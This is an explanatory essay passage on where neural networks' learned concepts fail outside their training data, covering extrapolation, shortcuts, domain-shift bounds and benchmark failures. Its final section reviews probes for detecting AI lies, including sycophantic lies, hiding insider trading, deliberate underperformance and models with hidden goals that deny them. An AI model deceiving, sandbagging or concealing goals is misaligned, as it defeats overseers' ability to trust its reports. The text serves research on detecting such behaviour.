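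Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, calculated exactly where the infinite-width theory fails for one kind of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sequence by applying the same weights at every step. In her simplest case the network just multiplies a signal by a random matrix of weights again and again, and she tracks the signal's average squared size per neuron, which starts at 1. According to the infinite-width theory it stays at 1. For a wide network, her exact result after c√n steps approaches

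(2/c²) × sinh(c²/2), where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2

For a width of 10,000, √n is 100, and the formula gives these values:

| Steps | Infinite-width theory | Seleznova's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 10 |

If a 1% error is acceptable, the infinite-width theory holds for about 70 steps. Quadrupling the width only doubles this number. The theory fails so early because the network reuses its weights, so any direction they happen to amplify grows again at every step. In an ordinary network, where each layer has its own weights, the theory holds until the depth is comparable to the width, which here would mean thousands of layers. Even then, the average size of the signal stays stable and only its fluctuations become large.

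Anyone can choose a tolerance and use Seleznova's formula to calculate the limit of this theory, just as they can use the relativistic formula to calculate the limit of Newton's formula for kinetic energy. Her formula covers linear networks with random weights. In her simulations of networks with two common kinds of nonlinear neuron, the signal grew even faster.

But this is a limit on a theory about untrained networks, and we can't use it to predict what a trained network will do with an unusual photograph. Two networks of the same design, one trained on X-rays and the other on street scenes, have the same L/n but different concepts, so L/n alone cannot determine where those concepts fail.

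A small 1/n does not always keep the corrections under control either. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) studies a neural network built to reproduce the predictions of a quantum field theory. The expected error was the theory's own result multiplied by 1/n, but some corrections depended on the cutoff in a way that adjusting the theory's constants could not remove, at least with that network design.

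### How a network decides what to merge

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, come closer to concepts. Their effective theory describes how a network learns to treat two inputs as alike or different. An input's representation is the pattern of activity that it produces in a hidden layer. The theory ignores the network's design and assumes only that the network is large and flexible and that the two representations start close together. It then follows three quantities during training: the distance between the representations, the difference between the outputs, and how well that difference lines up with the correct one. After van Rossem and Saxe fitted two constants for each network, the theory matched the training of several 20-layer networks with different connections and different kinds of neurons.

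For networks that start with small weights, the theory gives a simple formula for the end of training:

(distance between representations)² = constant × (distance between inputs) × (distance between correct outputs)

If two inputs have the same correct output, the right-hand side is zero and the network should merge their representations. Van Rossem and Saxe tested this with pictures of a blob whose position varied horizontally and vertically. A signal specified which position the network had to output. When it had to output the horizontal position, its representations of blobs that differed only in vertical position became nearly the same, and vice versa.

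The theory was accurate only in the second half of the 20-layer network. Van Rossem and Saxe explain this by its main assumption, that the representations of two inputs are close together. With small initial weights, each layer brings them closer, but in the early layers they are still too far apart for the theory's approximation to work. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 0.8, for example, 11% of it is left after ten layers and 1% after twenty. The theory fails for very large initial weights for the same reason. It also failed for a network with only two layers, which was not flexible enough and merged only one pair of inputs, when the theory predicted two pairs.

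The initial distance therefore works somewhat like an expansion parameter, although van Rossem and Saxe give no value at which the theory breaks down. They also see no clear way to extend the theory from pairs of inputs to large datasets. The theory reaches its limit in the early layers, but the network works normally there. Merging does limit the network's concepts, however, because a layer that has merged all vertical positions is of little use for a later task that depends on telling them apart.

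### Sloppy models

Training data often determine some parts of a model precisely and others hardly at all. Take a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, and two weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the features vary independently around zero, with a typical size of 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, and the measurements of y contain random noise of typical size 1. Fisher information measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in a parameter, compared with the noise. Per example, it is 1 for w₁ (the average of x₁²) and 0.0001 for w₂ (the average of x₂²). After 10,000 examples, the typical error is therefore 0.01 in the estimate of w₁ and 1 in the estimate of w₂.

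Scientists call a model sloppy when its Fisher information is this uneven. A few "stiff" combinations of parameters control nearly all its predictions, and the remaining "sloppy" ones can vary widely with little effect on them. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta and colleagues, 2013) finds that the same unevenness develops when physicists move from a microscopic theory to a coarser one, and argues that this is why simple large-scale theories work. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) extends the argument to complicated models in biology. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn and Abbott, 2021) connects stiff combinations with the relevant directions of renormalization and sloppy ones with the irrelevant directions.

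The boundary between stiff and sloppy is partly a convention. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) calls a model sloppy if its smallest Fisher information is less than about a thousandth of its largest, and notes that earlier work had set no clear cutoff. Enough data can still determine a sloppy parameter. In the example, the ratio is one to ten thousand, but 100 million training examples would reduce the error in w₂ to 0.01.

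Researchers can use the same measure to simplify a neural network by discarding the combinations of weights that the data cannot determine. Greenspan and colleagues describe a demonstration on a toy autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This is the result from physics most relevant to learned concepts, because it identifies which parts of a learned rule the training data do not determine. But Fisher information depends on the inputs used to calculate it, so a parameter that is sloppy on the training data may be stiff on other data.

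### Scale, locality and universality

Even proponents of the approach disagree about which scale to use. The forum post *Renormalization Redux* lists at least three candidates: the network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data. Greenspan and colleagues reply that physicists also remove detail in different ways and often arrive at the same large-scale theory. This reply works only if different methods also give the same result on neural networks, and at present they often do not. Greenspan and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained in different ways can break the same network's activity into different features.

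Another difficulty is that the neurons within a layer have no positions, so physicists cannot simplify a network by assuming that only neighbours interact. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) argues that people can learn the laws of physics because interactions are few and local. Among 20 particles, there are about a million possible interactions if any group of them can interact. If only pairs interact, there are 190. If the particles form a ring and interact only with their neighbours, there are 20, and if all of these have the same strength, a single number describes them.

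Other kinds of closeness might replace distance. Greenspan and colleagues suggest using whether pixels or words are neighbours, or how similarly the network treats two inputs. Roberts finds a different simplification in wide networks, though it comes from their size and not from what they have learned. For 1,000 training examples, a general description of the outputs could need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers. For an infinitely wide network, the description needs only about a million, one for each pair of examples, and the first correction for finite width raises this to about a trillion.

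A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* raised a related objection, asking whether a method based on averages could reveal anything about a tiger's organs, given chemical measurements from every point in its body. The reply gave the example of a semiconductor, where physicists describe the nearest impurities one by one and average over those further away. The hope is to describe a network's behaviour similarly, as a few specific mechanisms on top of an averaged background. *Renormalization Redux* also concedes that purely Gaussian models capture only correlations, and that their ability to learn to recognize handwritten digits, a popular test case, is an accident. *Is AI Physical?*, an earlier post in the same series, warns that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity.

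Physicists also rely on universality, meaning that systems with very different details behave alike on large scales. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must have this property. There is evidence for it in restricted settings, such as the match van Rossem and Saxe found across designs. Roberts also reports that different activation functions, which determine how strongly a neuron fires, fall into classes with similar large-scale behaviour. Without universality, researchers who found a concept's limits in one network would have to check them again in every retrained copy.

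### Shifts that make a small feature decisive

In Fermi's theory, a single ratio measures how close a process is to the limit of the theory's validity, although that limit can differ from one predicted quantity to another. A single distance from the training data cannot do the same for an image classifier, because photographs can differ from that data in lighting, angle, background, camera and subject, and the classifier may tolerate a large change in one of these but only a tiny change in another.

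A partial answer is to measure each kind of shift separately. Greenspan and colleagues describe experiments that change the data distribution very slightly and record how strongly each component of a network responds. These experiments show which components matter for a particular small shift, but they don't predict the effects of large or untested shifts.

The two-feature model shows how training data can mislead. Suppose a network has learned to compute x₁ + 5x₂, and an analyst leaves x₂ out of the description because it is very small in the training data. In use, x₂ then becomes as large as x₁.

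| | Training data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Typical size of x₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Typical contribution of x₂ to the output | 0.05 | 5 |
| Share of the output's variance due to x₂ | 0.25% | 96% |

The simplified description is almost perfect on the training data, but after the shift it misses nearly everything that determines the output, even though the network has not changed.

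The network's own rule may also be wrong. Suppose the correct weight on x₂ is 5. After 10,000 training examples, the network could easily have learned 4 or 6. This error would typically change its output by only 0.01 on the training data but by 1 after the shift. This is a mild case of underspecification, because the training data hardly distinguish these rules.

Greenspan and colleagues anticipate a related failure, caused by features that physicists call "dangerously irrelevant". Such a feature shrinks as the description becomes coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. They recommend measuring behaviours that would expose it. In the example, an analyst would have to test inputs with a large x₂, and would need some reason to suspect that such inputs might occur.

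A guarantee of separation of scales would face the same problem. Leaving out x₂ changes the output by five times the size of x₂, so a guarantee that the error will not exceed 0.25 holds only while x₂ stays between −0.05 and 0.05. This range is five times the feature's typical size in training, so the guarantee would almost never fail there, but it would fail for most inputs after the shift.

Physicists can sometimes rule out such a surprise. In muon decay, conservation of energy keeps the corrections to Fermi's theory tiny for every muon. No comparable law keeps x₂ small when a network receives new inputs. A guarantee about the network therefore requires either justifying a separate limit on the inputs or checking the size of x₂ while the network is in use.

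## Why learned concepts fail outside their training data

When an input is unlike the training data, a network's answer depends partly on the kind of function the network can compute, and partly on which rule it happened to learn out of the many that fit the training data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces. If the network has one input and one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one corner. Beyond the last corner, the network's output follows a straight line.

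In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce x² from examples between −3 and 3. Inside that range, a ReLU network can follow the curve closely with short straight pieces. Beyond it, the network extends its last piece, whose slope is close to the curve's slope at the edge. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so above 3 the network's prediction is roughly the tangent, 6x − 9.

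| x | True value, x² | Tangent, 6x − 9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 6% |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 25% |
| 30 | 900 | 171 | 81% |

The tangent is too low by exactly (x − 3)². The prediction is therefore acceptable up to x = 4 if we tolerate an error of 1, and up to x = 13 if we tolerate an error of 100. But calculating these limits requires knowing the true function, and the network's output doesn't show when the error is large. The network computes 8.4 at x = 2.9 and 171 at x = 30 in the same way, by multiplying x by a slope and adding a constant.

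Nuclear physicists can estimate where chiral perturbation theory fails because each correction helps them estimate the size of the next. The outermost piece of a ReLU network is a straight line, so it has no corrections to use this way. An analyst could compare its slope with those of the pieces further in. If the pieces are half a unit wide, the last three slopes are about 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, so the curve is bending upwards. But to extrapolate from this, the analyst would have to assume that the curve keeps bending the same way beyond 3, and no training example shows that it does.

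More examples from the same range do not solve the problem. Rocha and colleagues kept a network at 12 neurons and raised the number of examples from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12. The additional examples mostly improved the corners' positions, and none of them lay beyond 3.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of infinitely wide, two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with networks of ordinary size, the predictions became straight almost immediately outside the training data.

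Xu and colleagues also proved that, given enough data, such a network learns a linear function everywhere, including outside the training data, if the training examples cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors outside the training data were much larger when one input never varied during training or when some inputs were always negative. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so the training data do not cover the direction "camel without desert".

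Rocha and colleagues state two conditions for a ReLU network to extrapolate correctly. The network must be able to represent the true rule, and the training data must determine that rule. The function |x| meets both conditions if the training range includes its only corner, at zero. A sawtooth curve with fifty teeth meets only the first if the training data cover just three teeth.

They also argue that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is too strong if some error is acceptable. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is not equivalent to Einstein's, yet it stays accurate at speeds far beyond those in 's Gravesande's experiment. How far a learned rule generalizes depends on how quickly its predictions diverge from those of the true rule as inputs move away from the training data.

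How closely a network's output follows a straight line outside its training data also depends on the type of neuron. Networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, approach a constant. Networks of GELU neurons, a smoothed version of the ReLU that is common in language models, behave more like ReLU networks. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on x², and at x = 200 it output about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

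In large networks, normalization layers limit the size of internal activity, and many networks output probabilities, which cannot exceed one. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments on eight datasets in which the outputs of such networks tended towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the single answer that would minimize average training loss. For example, if 80% of a medical classifier's training patients were healthy, it might drift towards "80% likely to be healthy" for a scan unlike any it was trained on. This answer is as uninformed as the straight line, but harder to notice because it looks plausible.

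### Several rules that fit the same data

A network that can represent the right rule may still learn a different one when several rules fit the training data equally well. In this situation, called underspecification, which of them it learns depends on something other than the data.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the intended rule accepts strings of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data contain every string of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011 and nothing else" is right on every training example, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it fits the training data and is shorter to describe than the intended rule.

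Their theory assumes that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits. This works well for new examples from the training distribution, because there are few short rules and one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. If the intended rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and there are 100,000 training examples, the learner's error on new examples will almost certainly be below about 1%. But that guarantee holds even if the learner picks a shortcut instead of the intended rule, and it does not cover inputs from any other distribution.

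Yang and colleagues tested this on nested arithmetic problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. They trained two versions of the same six-layer network. The full-context version could read all the working so far, while the recursive version solved each subproblem in a fresh context and passed back only the answer. Yang and colleagues proved that a full-context network can carry out the recursive procedure with only slightly more layers and a constant factor more weights. Both versions were almost perfect when the working did not exceed the lengths seen in training, but they differed greatly on problems with longer working.

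| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Full context | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right, so the full-context version had lost nearly all its ability by the time the working was twice as long as in training.

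Yang and colleagues tested whether shortcuts could cause such failures by planting signals that predicted the answer during training. In one of six experiments, a value from an early step always equalled the final answer during training, and they broke this link in the test. Across the six experiments, the full-context version's accuracy fell from at least 99.7% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it gave the answer indicated by the planted signal in 70% to 99% of test cases. The recursive version, which had no access to the signals, scored between 86% and 99.7%.

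A shortcut can also fail on material from the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that if a shortcut is shorter than every rule that works from the subproblems alone, the network will get at least one subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears on its own. If the network got them all right, the shortcut applied to the isolated subproblems would itself be a rule that works from the subproblems alone, so it could not be shorter than every such rule.

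Hiding the context worked because the experimenters knew which parts were irrelevant, but nobody knows which parts are irrelevant for a concept like "honest". Goals can also be underspecified, when several would have earned the same reward in training.

### How varied data widen a regime

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to vary the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns of arbitrary words. For example, a network should complete "sun moon" with "moon" after seeing "cat dog dog" (ABB), but with "sun" after seeing "cat dog cat" (ABA).

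Li and Webb tested whether a network had learned the patterns themselves or something about particular words. They replaced the network's internal signal for one pattern with its signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched to match. The answer never switched with a vocabulary of 50 words, switched 5% of the time with 100 words, and nearly always switched with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two, with the vocabulary still at 100 words, raised the rate from 5% to 95%. They took these measurements when each network first became accurate. After much longer training, networks with small vocabularies also began to use the general rule.

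In another experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on data in which half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. A network could therefore get every training example right by memorizing each word's role. They then tested the networks with the roles swapped. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary succeeded, even though memorizing roles would also have fit their training data.

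Variety in the training data probably helps because it makes the shortcut longer. Memorizing which of two roles each word has takes one bit per word, so going from 100 words to 10,000 raises the length from 100 bits to 10,000, while the general rule stays the same length. Variety can therefore favour the intended rule even if no training example contradicts the shortcut.

The design of the network made little difference. Even a plain network without attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another, learned the general rule when the vocabulary was large. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, limiting what the network could read was decisive, because the training data contained an easy shortcut and the limit hid it. Li and Webb's design changes did not hide any cues, and their large vocabularies made the shortcut hard to learn.

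Li and Webb note that it is unclear how this process works in large models with mixed training data. The kind of variety also matters. For example, many more photographs of camels in deserts would not enable a network to distinguish the camel from the desert.

### A bound on the error after a shift

Learning theory has a general result on how much worse a classifier can become on a new distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to some class H, such as all the classifiers that a network of a given design can represent. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, their bound is

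error of h on new data ≤ error of h on old data + ½d + λ

Half the distance d is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often a pair disagrees on the old data and how often it disagrees on the new data. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of old-data error and new-data error that any single classifier in H can achieve. If the old error is 2%, ½d is 10% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 15%.

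The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves the best joint error, h*:

1. On the new data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the old data.
3. On the old data, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they disagree no more often than the sum of their errors there.

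Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

Underspecification makes the distance large. Suppose a network's design allows two rules that agree on all the old data and disagree on all the new data. Then ½d is 1, and the bound places no limit on the error. This can happen even if the class contains a rule that is right everywhere, which makes λ zero. Yang and colleagues' full-context network failed in this kind of situation.

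Engineers can estimate the distance d between old and new inputs, without labels, by training another classifier to tell them apart. The estimate is near zero if this classifier does no better than chance, and as large as possible if it makes no mistakes. But this gives only a lower limit on d. The bound requires an upper limit, which is too hard to compute even for simple linear classifiers.

Ben-David and colleagues tested this limit on Amazon reviews, using classifiers trained to label reviews of one kind of product as positive or negative and then applied to reviews of clothing. For classifiers trained on books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing. The limits were therefore useless, but the distances were still informative because classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors.

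λ includes an error on the new data, so nobody can measure it without labels from the new distribution. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those labels would not need a classifier trained elsewhere. They assumed λ was negligible for the reviews because much of the language of praise and complaint is the same for every product. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable", and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) still considers it generally impractical to evaluate.

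Engineers sometimes train a network to represent old and new inputs in the same way, which makes the distance small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how badly this can go. In their example, each input is a single number:

- The old inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the right answer is "yes" above −½.
- The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the right answer is "yes" below 1½.

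The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is right on both, so λ is zero. Now suppose the network adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both sets then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and the distance between them is zero. But "yes" now means above ½ for the old inputs and below ½ for the new ones, so a classifier that is perfect on the old inputs is wrong on all the new ones. Aligning the inputs raised λ from 0 to 1, and nobody could have detected this without labels for the new inputs.

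Every method needs an assumption about the new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers new inputs of a kind that never occurs in the old data. Two possible worlds can have the same labels for all the old data but opposite labels for these inputs. A learner with only the old data must give the same answers in both worlds, so if these inputs make up 40% of the new data, its error is at least 20% in at least one world.

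Because probabilities can't exceed one, physicists could calculate an upper limit on the energy at which Fermi's theory fails. No comparable rule connects the right labels for new inputs to those for old ones.

### Holes inside the regime

These mechanisms suggest that a concept works near its training data and fails further away. The strongest current models also fail on inputs that look ordinary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four variants that differ in details such as names, wording or layout.

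The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The same models averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because one mistake in 16 tries fails the whole family. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would pass only 61% of families. The real scores are higher because the mistakes are concentrated on particular questions.

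The pattern of mistakes is more revealing than the drop itself. Kelly and colleagues tested each model six times on each of the four variants in a family. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistakes had them on only one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Failing one variant was only weak evidence that a model would fail another. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models made 78 mistakes in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 in 324 on the other three combined.

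Newton's formula fails only at high speeds, so a physicist who finds it accurate enough at a tenth of the speed of light can trust it at every lower speed. In the failures that Kelly and colleagues found, however, a question can fall outside a model's regime of validity while very similar questions fall inside it. Testing a model on three variants of a question therefore doesn't establish that it can answer a fourth.

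Some of these holes may be edges that people do not notice, because a question can be worded much like others but differ greatly from them in a way that affects the network's performance. Models from different companies fail on the same variant, which suggests that something about it is harder for them. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to about 16% of the failures. Measuring the overlap might show that these questions exceed an ordinary limit on how much of it the models can handle.

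Shortcuts explain another group of mistakes, about 8% of wrong answers, in which the model answered the familiar version of a question. For example, it gave the standard solution to a well-known riddle after the questioner had changed a key condition. Recalling the standard solution works for nearly every copy of the riddle in print, so it would seldom produce errors on training data. An AI judge assigned these causes, and the percentages are approximate.

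Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Reasoning can help a model catch a slip in a procedure, but it helps less when the model has misread the picture.

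The exam does not measure how common such failures are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered wrongly. But 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the questions were finished, so the failures are not limited to the models used to select the questions. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated tries.

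Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. If a regime of validity requires every answer to be within tolerance, questions of the second kind are neither inside nor outside it. When a model's output is partly random, the definition of the regime also has to specify how often the answer must be right.

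## Whether internal representations of a concept hold on new inputs

When a model gives a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question, it may have failed to compute the right concept, or it may have computed the concept but not used it in the answer. Researchers look for the concept in the model's internal activity to find out which. But the probes they use are also trained on examples, so they can fail on new inputs too.

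### Directions and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. After each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers, so each list is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If truth is one of them, the points for true statements lie further along some direction than the points for false ones.

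To find such a direction, researchers record the activity for labelled examples and train a probe on it, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common design. They subtract the average activity from each example to get h, and then calculate

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

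w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight in w and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels, and w is then the truth direction. A simpler method finds the direction by subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) defines it as the chance that the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 5, and two false ones score 1 and 4. The probe ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0.

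The AUROC does not depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". If a new kind of text added 10 to every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but a probe that labels statements scoring above 3.5 as true would label every statement as true.

A probe therefore has its own regime of validity, and a model may correctly distinguish true statements from false ones on inputs where the probe misclassifies them.

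### Negated statements

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the first kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements did well on negated ones.

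A score near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, because it means the probe is picking up a strong signal with the wrong sign. Activity that recorded only whether the city and the country belong together would have this effect, since a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that does not reverse accounted for about 10%. Deeper in the network, the second direction accounted for the larger share. The model did compute a version of truth that does not reverse under negation, but a probe on an early layer missed it.

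Some probe results may reflect little more than the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on word patterns alone, without access to a model. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, such a classifier got every statement with "smaller" wrong, a score of 0.00. On the same test, published truth probes had scored 0.07 with a 13-billion-weight model, little better than the word patterns, and 0.55 with a 70-billion-weight model, barely above chance.

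### From stated facts to lies

Truth probes can transfer well between topics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

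The same probes failed almost entirely on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model a science question on its own, then asking it again as a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a lie when the model switched to that answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, so a direction that covers sycophantic lies exists, but training on one kind of truth does not find it.

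*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) treated it as evidence against a universal truth signal that probes transferred poorly between tasks and that probes for different tasks were nearly orthogonal. The joint training result weakens that inference. A narrow dataset underspecifies a probe, as it does a network, because many directions separate the true statements in it from the false ones.

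Ying and colleagues also predicted how well a probe would transfer by measuring the angle between its direction and that of a probe trained on the new data, giving more weight to dimensions in which the new activity varies a lot. This adjusted angle accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. But training the second probe requires labels for the new data. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues also requires such labels, so neither method can locate a limit without labeled examples from beyond it.

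Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on two other kinds: hiding insider trading in a report and deliberately underperforming. The probe scored 0.706 and 0.606, respectively. They then used labelled examples from the new settings to choose about 15 of the main directions in which the role-play activity varies, and restricted the probe to those. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832, although the probe's weights still came only from role-play. When another language model chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without any target data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

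### Lies and their correlates

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what deception probes track when they fail. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's usual one. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed when the true and the false answer appeared under the same character's instructions. In many earlier training sets, the instructions alone had revealed which answers were lies.

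They also built three test sets in which truth and a common correlate point in opposite directions:

- Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the more likely one.
- The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all of them. This result is encouraging, but the probe's designers already knew which correlates to remove.

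Average scores can hide such failures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.98 for a lie detector on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses were spontaneous. The rest followed an instruction to deceive. Two versions of the detector scored 0.72 and 0.53 at distinguishing spontaneous lies from truthful answers to the same prompt. A change of topic can also be a weak test. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two, but all the sentences used the same template.

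More varied training data helps probes work on new inputs. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a lie, and a reader could detect nearly all of these lies from the text. The researchers then tested the probes on models that had been given hidden goals through separate training. Two models deny having a particular goal, but only one of them is lying. The best probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on data like its training data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

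The two transcripts have the same form, so wording cannot explain this result. A model might still respond differently to a goal simply because it was trained on that goal. An earlier study found probes ineffective in this setting, so at least part of that failure probably came from the probes.

New inputs can also differ from the training data in length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to detect requests for cyberattacks in short prompts generalized poorly to long ones.

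### Sparse-autoencoder features

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets to compare plain probes, which can use every dimension, with probes built from a few dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. For eight of these datasets, they also changed the inputs, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The plain probes did better overall on the changed inputs, although researchers had hoped that the sparse autoencoder probes would pick up fewer accidental correlates.

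Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result for harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. Their test set drew on new sources and included new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A plain probe scored 0.999 on this test set. Probes that used about 20 dictionary entries were nearly perfect on the original kind of data but clearly worse on the test set.

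The dictionary was more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the plain probe as well.

For more abstract concepts, neither sparse autoencoder dictionary entries nor plain probes are reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether each method could detect if a question is answerable from the information given. On the training data, the best dictionary entries were right about 80% of the time and plain probes about 90%. Both gave erratic results on other material, such as equations with unknown variables or questions about celebrities. At one layer, the dictionary contained good entries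 for the new material, but searching with the training data turned up different ones. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a change to autoencoder training that improves performance on new data, though plain probes still perform better.

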